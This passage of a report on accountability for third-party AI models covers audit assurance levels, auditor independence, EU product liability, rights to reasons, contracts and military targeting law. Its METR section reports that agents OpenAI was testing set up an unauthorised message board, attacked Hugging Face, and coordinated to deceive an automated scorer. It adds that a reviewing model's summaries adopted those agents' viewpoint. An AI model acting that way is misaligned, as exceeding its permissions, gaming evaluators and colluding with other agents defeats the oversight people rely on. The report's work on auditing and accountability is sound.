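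Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the cost estimates carefully, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between the levels.

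The paper also proposes that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, such as the model version and safety settings. If any of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a review. A deployer would want to know about much smaller changes than a regulator concerned with cyberattacks would, because a minor update can alter how a model reads payslips.

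### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and what they could not examine. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another one.

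The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in depth with nine researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including their full written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so they could deceive it. No outsider could have learned this by querying the public models.

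The investigators also checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor who can compare two sets of records this way relies less on the company's word that it has handed over everything.

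But there was a great deal they could not see:

- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that it had also cut off its own researchers' access.
- **OpenAI's systems.** The investigators could request more data, and OpenAI supplied some, but they could not search its infrastructure themselves.
- **The wider causes and consequences.** They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and these did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.
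- **Most of the text.** There was too much to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to say whether anything important was missing. They marked one passage, about how the main model was trained and used, as redacted.

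Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their data proved insufficient. Both points are fair. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, because the investigators could check one set of records against another. They had no permission to investigate whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, so the report is not evidence that it has.

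METR has since gained broader access at another company, Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic also said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The access could let METR examine problems before they cause an incident, though Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

### Who pays the auditor?

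Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, which the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, which it does not hire. The OpenAI investigation had features of both. METR took no payment, but the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free API credits, and they negotiated the scope of their work with the company. METR can afford to refuse fees because it has other funding. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

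Donations can create a conflict of interest too. Transluce, a non-profit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were personal donations without conditions, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks from other fields under which getting 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client may threaten an audit firm's independence. Those benchmarks concern clients rather than individual donors, but employees may own shares that would lose value after a damaging report. Because Transluce publishes the figures, readers can take this into account.

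An auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but even then the auditor will hope the company hires it again. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company, require waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and make the terms of each audit public. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. A group of cities could pay for a joint test of the products they all use, which would make the auditor answerable to the buyers. But only the developer can give the auditor access to the weights.

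### Can a deployer rely on someone else's audit?

The benefits office can use an audit of a developer to judge how far to trust the developer's documents. If an AAL-2 auditor has reproduced the results of the internal tests behind a system card, the office has better reason to believe them. The office still doesn't know how often its own product makes mistakes, because the auditor tested a different system on different inputs. For example, a finding that a model gives little help with cyberattacks is no evidence that it reads payslips correctly.

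The office should therefore look beyond the conclusion of any audit a vendor shows it and find out which version the auditor tested, whether the filters were on, what the auditor could not see, and whether the company could edit the report. The word "audit" may also be misleading. Some people had taken METR for an auditor, but *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

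An audit of a particular use is more helpful. Cen and Alur describe New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for unequal effects on certain groups. The audit must take place before a tool is first used and every year after that, and a summary must be public. A similar audit of the benefits product could use past applications for which experienced staff had worked out the correct outcomes again, including enough from people with irregular earnings to give a useful error rate for that group.

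The office can compare those outcomes with the product's answers without the developer's permission, but its contract with the software firm might prevent it from giving an outsider access. Before signing, the office should therefore obtain the right to bring in an auditor. The auditor would also need a version of the product that doesn't change during the audit and, in confidence, the firm's instructions and filters. With these, the auditor could find out whether a wrong refusal came from the model or from something the firm had added.

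## Who answers when a third-party model causes harm?

If an auditor traces the wrong refusal to the model or to the software firm's instructions, somebody still has to justify the decision to the applicant, make up for what she lost, and prevent the same error from harming others. The organisation that owes her an answer may have to rely on another organisation, which may not know about her, to repair the fault.

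### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that software makes this problem worse, because groups write programs and often include components from elsewhere. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the contributors are now separate companies, each of which keeps control of its own part while the others use it.

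They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further along. The benefits office knows its reseller and the software firm, and may know the developer. The developer sees requests from the software firm's account but may not know that they concern benefits. Assessing the risks properly requires knowing how the model was built and where people use it, and often nobody in the chain knows both.

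A large developer depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to run its product without the developer. Cobbe and colleagues describe take-it-or-leave-it contracts in which the provider can change or withdraw the service at any time and disclaims responsibility for what results from its use. Software vendors in the 1990s had similar terms, but they gave customers a copy of the software on disk, whereas an API provider keeps control of the model after the sale.

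Their main warning to lawmakers is that the law can give a duty to a party that cannot perform it. Under the draft AI Act of the time, a customer that used a model for a purpose the developer had not intended could have become responsible for how the developer trained and tested it. The customer could not have complied, though it might have been tempted to pretend, and the developer would have had no such responsibility. The final Act addresses part of this criticism by giving developers their own documentation duties. The paper analyzes how these chains work and has no figures on how often victims fail to find anyone responsible.

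### When the nearest person takes the blame

When a system causes harm, people often blame the person who touched it last. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the readings operators relied on were misleading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had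 known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged and set it off, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was not blameless, since police had found that a television show was streaming on the driver's phone. But the case shows that one person can bear all the legal blame even when a company designed the car, the software and the job.

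The caseworker who confirmed the refusal is in a similar position but, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had the necessary information in the applicant's file and the benefit rules. Whether it is fair to blame the caseworker depends mostly on the working conditions. If the office expects 60 files in a seven-hour day, each one gets seven minutes, which is too little to read a set of scanned payslips and check every condition. An office that sets such a target has decided that caseworkers will mostly confirm what the system suggests, and it should not describe them as a safeguard.

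### Should the deployer answer, or the developer?

One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the model's output harmed nobody until someone acted on it. The model produced the words "probably ineligible", and the office turned them into a refusal. The office also chose to use AI for benefits, keeps whatever money the system saves, and is the only organisation involved that the applicant has dealt with. If it could send her to the vendor, any public body could escape its legal duties by buying software. Holding the office responsible also gives it a strong reason to test the system. In the earlier example, before the first real refusal, a trial on old applications would have shown a 30% error rate for people with irregular earnings.

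The argument works well for this applicant because the office can reverse the decision and pay her within days, without waiting for anyone to settle a technical dispute. It works badly for the next applicant in another city. If 200 cities use the product, each has to discover the fault and pay for it separately, and none can correct the model.

A developer could correct a fault in the model itself once for everybody. It has the weights, the training data and the internal test results, and it decided what to test and what to disclose. It also earns money from every request, including those that produce wrong answers. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For such a fault, that is often the developer, which can also spread the cost over all its customers.

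In the benefits case, who should answer depends on where the fault arose. If the model learned in pretraining to treat gaps between jobs as suspicious, only the developer can train it differently, although the developer may never have heard of this benefit or its rules. If the software firm fine-tuned the model on a city's mistaken decisions, the developer did not know of the fault and could not have prevented it. A developer that had to answer for both faults would be insuring every use of its model. It might ban the model's use in benefits decisions, which would protect some applicants but leave public offices with fewer products to choose from.

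Cobbe and colleagues favour allocating responsibility according to what each party does in the chain. This approach is appealing because it gives each party a reason to look after the part it controls, without making it answer for things it could not have changed. In the benefits case, responsibility might be divided as follows.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
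| Developer | Training, internal tests and model updates | Weaknesses it knew of or could reasonably have found, and changes it made without notice |
| Software firm | Choice of model, instructions, filters, fine-tuning data and the line between piles | How the product treats irregular earnings, and whether anyone tested this before the sale |
| Benefits office | The decision to use the product, its own tests, staffing and appeals | The refusal itself, and continuing to use the product after errors appeared |
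| Caseworker | Whether to check the file against the rules | Failing to check, if there was time and authority to do so |

The applicant cannot see who controlled what, and each company can blame another. Sometimes nobody's part looks faulty on its own. The model may count payslip gaps only slightly against an applicant, and the firm's instruction to flag incomplete records may be sensible, but together they put her application in the third pile.

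Control is therefore a good basis for dividing the cost among the companies, but it shouldn't determine whom the applicant may approach. She should be able to get her answer and her money from the office, which can then recover a share from whoever controlled the faulty part. This is fair to the office only if it has a way to recover that share and isn't held responsible for failing to do the impossible.

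### Can a deployer correct a model it cannot change?

A deployer with no access to a model can still adjust its outputs. For instance, the benefits office could require a higher refusal score before it puts someone with two jobs in the third pile. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections on a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes. They used 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario, 97,599 for domestic students and 70,951 for international students.

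The college's advisers contact students whom such a model flags as at risk. The model can mistakenly flag a student who would have succeeded anyway, which takes up an adviser's time. It can also predict success for a student who is struggling, which leaves that student off the advisers' list.

The researchers could not run their corrections on the commercial system, so they simulated the purchasing constraints. They trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data, then treated it as a sealed product, using only corrections that did not require inspecting or retraining it. They tested the corrections on 42,138 records that were not used to train the replica. The table gives the results for corrections aimed at the gap between domestic and international students, with the domestic figure first in each pair.

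| Correction | Students predicted to succeed | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 79.4% / 91.6% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| A separate adjustment of scores for each group | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline cases by group | 71.3% / 92.1% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Reversing the predictions that seem most biased | 75.6% / 91.2% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
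| Replacing some predictions with those of a stand-in model | 75.6% / 95.6% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
| A separate cut-off for each group, aiming for equal rates | 47.0% / 43.6% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

Only the last correction brought the two groups' predicted success rates close together, and it flagged more than half of all students, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

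Two corrections widened the gap because they treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but they already had the higher predicted success rate. The stand-in model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers set the relabelling method to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, the gap shrank from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the system then missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%.

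One correction for gender was the clearest case of what the researchers call fairness theatre, in which the figures on a dashboard improve while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. The correction almost eliminated the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised successful students, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men.

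These figures come from one college and one replica of the commercial system, and McConvey and colleagues could not check how closely the replica matched the original. They also did not test what the college could have achieved with full access. Some of the conflict would have remained even then, because no method can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once when groups actually succeed at different rates. The study is good evidence that adjusting outputs is a weak remedy, but it doesn't show that access to the model would have provided a strong one.

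The results are a reason not to require the benefits office to make a vendor's model fair by correcting its outputs. Under that requirement, the office might buy a correction that improves its statistics but harms applicants. A deployer that cannot repair a model can still measure its errors by group, report them to the vendor, and stop using it for people for whom it is unreliable. For example, the office could send every application with irregular earnings straight to a caseworker, without the system's suggestion. It is reasonable to hold the office responsible if it doesn't do this once it knows, or should know, about the errors.

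### Compensation under EU product law

In the EU, people injured by a faulty AI product will soon find it easier to claim from the companies that made it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that companies first supply after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was at fault.

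The directive doesn't compensate the refused applicant, because her loss is purely financial. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself. She might have a claim if the refusal had made her ill, but she would also have to show that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect.

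A hospital example illustrates the rules better. Suppose the same software firm sells a hospital a product that uses the same developer's model to sort referral letters by urgency. The product puts an urgent letter in the routine pile, a nurse confirms the choice, and the patient loses the sight in one eye.

- **The software firm** is liable as the manufacturer. Software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product also counts as its manufacturer, which ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out to firms that sell AI agents under their own name.
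- **The developer** is liable too if its model was a defective component. It can escape by proving that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from the firm's instructions to it. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.
- **The reseller** is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
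- **The hospital** is not liable under the directive for merely using the product, although it may be liable for negligence under national law. It would count as a manufacturer if it built the tool for its own use or substantially modified it.

The patient can claim the whole amount from either the firm or the developer, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. Neither can reduce the compensation by blaming the nurse, because a third party's mistake does not lessen a manufacturer's liability to the victim. This protects against the moral crumple zone, at least for compensation. An open-source developer that releases a model outside any commercial activity is exempt, and the company that builds the model into a product is liable instead.

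The rules on evidence matter most for models that outsiders cannot inspect. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was required to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions. A product that lacks legally required logs can be presumed defective for breaking safety rules.

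If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under the directive, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make proof difficult. Testing the product with queries could therefore be enough to support a claim. If it misfiled 40 of 200 similar urgent letters, the patient would have good evidence of a likely defect without access to the model's weights.

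Defendants can rebut every presumption. A developer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence might succeed for a deeply hidden flaw in a large model, but it should fail for a fault that anyone could have found by testing the product on a few hundred letters.

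Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control. A warning that the product "can make mistakes" does not make a defective product safe. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They normally cannot sue more than ten years after the product was first supplied.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, to help with claims under national rules on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and made causation easier to prove, including for losses that product law leaves out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of the members of the European Parliament who want a replacement, partly because responsibility is hard to assign along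 the chain.

The Parliament is divided. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. A centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Neither argument addresses the benefits case, because the new product rules already cover software that causes a fire or an injury, and fines under the AI Act do not compensate the person whose benefits an office wrongly refused.

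### A right to reasons

The applicant may have a better claim to an explanation than to compensation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result, and an Austrian court found that the company had not given enough information.

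The Court of Justice held that a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations described earlier. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in cases involving trade secrets.

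The ruling helps people more than the disclosure laws do, because a vendor can no longer end the discussion by saying its method is confidential. It is less clear how anyone using a language model would comply. The office could give the applicant a counterfactual, but nobody can reliably state the principles the model applied. The ruling does not settle whether a counterfactual alone would be enough.

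The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and concerns automated decisions, so the office might reply that a caseworker made this decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on the score. An office whose caseworkers mostly confirm the system's suggestion would struggle to show that its case is different.

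The GDPR places the main duty on the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data. Cobbe and colleagues think customers of AI services will usually be the controllers, while providers describe themselves as mere processors, even though the providers understand the model and the customers do not. The contract does not determine who the controller is, because the EU Court of Justice looks at who actually influences the processing. But the real roles become clear only if someone sues or persuades a regulator to investigate.

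Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the decision was not fully automated. If a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so someone refused a benefit in 2026 probably cannot rely on this right.

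An office could comply with Article 86 without examining the model's internals by stating how the system sorted the application, what the caseworker did with the result, and which condition the applicant did not meet.

### Vendors and lenders under US law

US law has no equivalent general right to an explanation, but it has had a strong one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the ones that actually determined the decision, even if the lender used a complicated model or bought the model from a vendor.

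A lender using a vendor's model must therefore either get reasons from the vendor or work them out by altering the inputs. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. As the Shapley values example showed, a different comparison can produce a different list of reasons, so a refused borrower might not learn that a second job had counted against them. The benefits applicant would have no right to reasons under this law, because a benefit is not credit.

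*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He alleges that they had delegated to its software a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. The judge dismissed a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

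These rulings decided which claims could go ahead, not whether Workday's software discriminated. Even so, a firm that sells software for sorting people can no longer assume that only its customers will be sued. By the same reasoning, the software firm in the benefits case looks more like an agent than the developer does, because it built a product to sort applications. The developer supplied a general model and may not have known what it would be used for. The applicant would also need to link the refusal to a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and irregular earnings are not one.

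### How contracts move the risk

When the law does not assign a loss, contracts usually do, and the companies with the most bargaining power write them. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another. Large AI developers commonly offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims over a model's outputs, but this does not cover an office that has wrongly refused benefits. An indemnity also depends on the provider's ability to pay. A small software firm could promise to cover everything and then go bankrupt after the first large claim.

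A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the office pays the software firm €80,000 a year, and the firm pays the developer €20,000 a year for the API requests behind the product. Both contracts cap liability at one year's fees. The office finds it has wrongly refused 60 people, and putting this right costs an average of €4,000 each, or €240,000 in total. Even if the fault was entirely in the developer's model, the firm would pay the office at most €80,000, and the developer would pay the firm at most €20,000.

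| Party | Can recover | Ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | €80,000 from the software firm | €160,000 |
| Software firm | €20,000 from the developer | €60,000 |
| Developer | Nothing | €20,000 |

The developer is the only party that could repair the model, but it pays a twelfth of the cost. A contract that also excludes indirect losses, or all responsibility for the accuracy of outputs, could reduce its share to nothing. Contracts can also leave customers with losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

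Under the EU's product liability directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. National law and the companies' own agreements determine how they split the compensation. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. The European Parliament and Council wanted to support small firms, but such a waiver can leave the manufacturer paying for a fault in a component it could not inspect.

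The office is unlikely to get anyone to accept unlimited liability. It has a better chance of negotiating a higher cap for specific failures, such as an unannounced change of model or a known weakness that the firm did not disclose. The firm controls these, so it can reduce the risk, and an insurer may be willing to cover what remains. The firm would want the same terms from the developer but would probably not get them.

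Audit rights can help the office find a fault before it becomes expensive, but McConvey and colleagues cite research showing that these rights are often useless in practice, because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate only as far as they must. If a clause only allows the office to "audit the system", the two sides may disagree about what that includes. The researchers recommend contracts that require regular audits, set agreed limits on disparities between groups, and provide remedies when a product exceeds those limits.

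For the benefits office, such a clause could require a test every three months on 200 past applications from people with irregular earnings. If the product made 16 or more errors, the firm would have 30 days to correct it. During that time, the office would stop paying and caseworkers would handle such applications themselves. If the product also failed the next test, the office could leave without a penalty. The office would need to keep enough trained caseworkers to sort applications by hand, or it could not realistically use the clause.

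## Can armed forces meet the law of war with a model they cannot inspect?

An army cannot undo an air strike the way a benefits office can reverse a refusal and pay what it owes, so many of its legal duties apply before and during an attack. These duties come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, and bind states and members of their armed forces, whoever supplied the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes this law and helps develop it. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that the people who use an AI system must comply with the law, because the system itself cannot.

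### What the law requires

Many rules of the law of war are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Four duties matter most when armed forces use a model to help choose targets.

- **Weapons review (Article 36).** A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
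- **Precautions in attack (Article 57).** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must try to minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Command responsibility (Articles 86 and 87).** Commanders must prevent, stop and report breaches by people under their command. They share responsibility for a breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent or punish it.
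- **Investigation.** Commanders who learn of a breach must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and information available. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, adds that an operation generally requires more care the more it endangers civilians.

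By June 2025, 175 states had joined the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law still binds these four states. It consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as law. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, points out that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to take precautions.

It is less clear whether customary law requires weapons reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that the United States conducts them as a matter of policy while denying that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel recommends reviews without calling them a general obligation. Buchan thinks both countries must still review weapons before using them, because the 1949 Geneva Conventions require every state to ensure respect for the law of war. Joining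 the Protocol doesn't guarantee that a state conducts reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct them.

### Does software that only gives advice need a review?

Article 36 can apply to a language model that ranks buildings, even though the model does not fire anything, because the article also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan defines these as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes software that helps people identify enemy fighters or buildings, even if a person makes every final decision, but not software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship. The ICRC likewise wants a legal review of any decision-support system that forms part of the process of using a weapon.

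The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether it reviews a piece of software may depend on how closely the software is connected to a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. A reviewer could more easily leave out a program that runs on a separate computer and whose suggestions an officer copies into a strike plan, although it could cause the same mistake as the sensor.

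A general-purpose model can also become a means of warfare even if nobody bought it for that purpose. Staff might first use it to summarise supply reports and later ask it which buildings to attack. Buchan argues that surveillance software developed for the police needs a review once a state decides it would be useful in war. By the same reasoning, the army should review the language model before anyone uses it to rank buildings as targets.

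### Reviewing a model that someone else trained

The buyer has to conduct its own review. It cannot rely on the vendor's view that the product is lawful, or on another state's review. Buchan notes that the vendor's claims about accuracy may be wrong, and that the buyer may combine the product with weapons the vendor never considered.

The reviewers are usually lawyers, so they depend on technical experts to tell them how a system works and how it performed in tests. Buchan would require these experts to convince the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. An army's experts would struggle to do this for a commercial language model whose weights and training data they have never seen. The reviewers can then refuse approval or restrict the model's use, for instance to stable environments or to work under direct human control. They might let the model summarise reports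 but not rank targets, and require it to link every statement to the original report.

Vendor updates complicate legal review. Buchan would require a new review after a material change but not continuous review. Modifying defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The ICRC similarly wants new tests and an updated review whenever a modification alters what a system does. The buyer of a language model may not know whether an update has altered anything important until it repeats its tests, so it has to either test every update to find out whether a review is needed or keep using a fixed version.

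### A strike on the wrong building

In an invented case, an army fighting in a city uses a commercial language model to summarise intelligence and rank buildings as possible targets. The vendor runs the model on a secure military network, and the army has only black-box access. One night, the model ranks a warehouse third out of 40 buildings. According to its summary, an armed group stores rockets there and lorries arrive after dark. An officer reads the summary, sees lorries outside in a drone image, and approves a strike. The warehouse belongs to a relief organisation that uses it to store food, and the strike kills 11 people.

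When investigators open the original reports, they find that an informant had described rockets in a different warehouse, 400 metres up the same street. The lorries appeared in a separate drone report, and the model had treated the two buildings as one.

| What the investigators want to know | Who could tell them |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive, and what did it write? | The army, if it saved the full inputs and outputs |
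| Did the original reports support the summary? | The army, by comparing them |
| What did the officer read, and how much time was there? | The army, from its access logs and an interview |
| Which version, instructions and filters were in use? | The army for what it logged, and the vendor for the rest |
| Does the model make this mistake repeatedly? | The army, if the same version is still running; otherwise only with the vendor's help |
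| Did the developer know of this weakness? | Only the developer |
| Did something in the training data make the mistake more likely? | The developer could look for evidence, but might have to retrain the model to be sure |
| Exactly how did the model come to merge these two reports? | Probably nobody, even with the weights |

The investigators can identify the error in an afternoon without access to the model's internals. They can also look for its cause by running the reports through the same version 100 times, then changing the street name in one report and running them all 100 more times. If the model merges the warehouses in 30 of the first 100 runs and none of the second 100, the shared street name helps cause the error. The army could then warn every unit about similar addresses, even though nobody had explained how the shared name leads the model to merge the warehouses.

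Other possible causes would be harder to find. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that an operator who relies on a black-box API and the vendor's documents may be unable to work out why a system suppressed or altered an output. For example, a vendor's filter might have removed a sentence that gave the rockets' exact location. They want the armed forces to keep their own logs, covering much the same things as the benefits office's records, plus any rules that a request triggered. Their proposal is conceptual and untested, but in this case the armed forces could use such a log to answer most of the questions in the upper half of the table.

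The relief organisation would have much less information. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box" in which the model is opaque and the military keeps its use of the model secret. Even if the army's investigators did excellent work, outsiders might never see it.

### Who broke the law?

Whether the officer breached Article 57 depends on what was feasible. If the officer had 20 minutes and could open the original reports with one click, checking them was feasible, and approving the strike based on the summary would be hard to defend. The drone image does little for the officer's defence, because it confirmed the lorries but not the rockets. The officer would have a better defence if rockets were already in the air and there were two minutes to decide. When there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building is in military use, the Protocol requires attackers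 to presume that it is not.

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. Criminal liability for attacking civilians generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not enough. But the state is responsible under the Protocol for everything its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for a breach even if no individual has committed a crime.

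Command responsibility covers breaches by subordinates, and the model is not a subordinate, so the commander is not responsible on this basis if the officer acted reasonably. But a commander who had received three reports of officers approving strikes without opening the evidence, and did nothing, could share responsibility for the next officer's breach. A commander who plans attacks also has a direct duty under Article 57, and could breach it by demanding so many approvals per hour that nobody has time to verify a target.

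If the army never reviewed the model, its state may also have breached Article 36, whatever the officer did that night. The officer might still take all the blame, as in the moral crumple zones described earlier, because the officer's name is on the approval and there may be no named person responsible for the missing review.

### Does the officer need an explanation?

The ICRC's strictest demand is for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. The ICRC argues that users who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a specific military target, which makes the weapon indiscriminate.

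The model in the warehouse case only gives advice, and the ICRC's recommendations for such tools are less absolute. Developers should make them as transparent as possible, so that users can understand how inputs lead to outputs and challenge the result. Users must check the output against all other reasonably available information and never treat it as the sole basis for a legal judgement. Armed forces should review how the tool performed after they use it. If they find a serious problem, they should stop using the tool until it has been fixed and retested.

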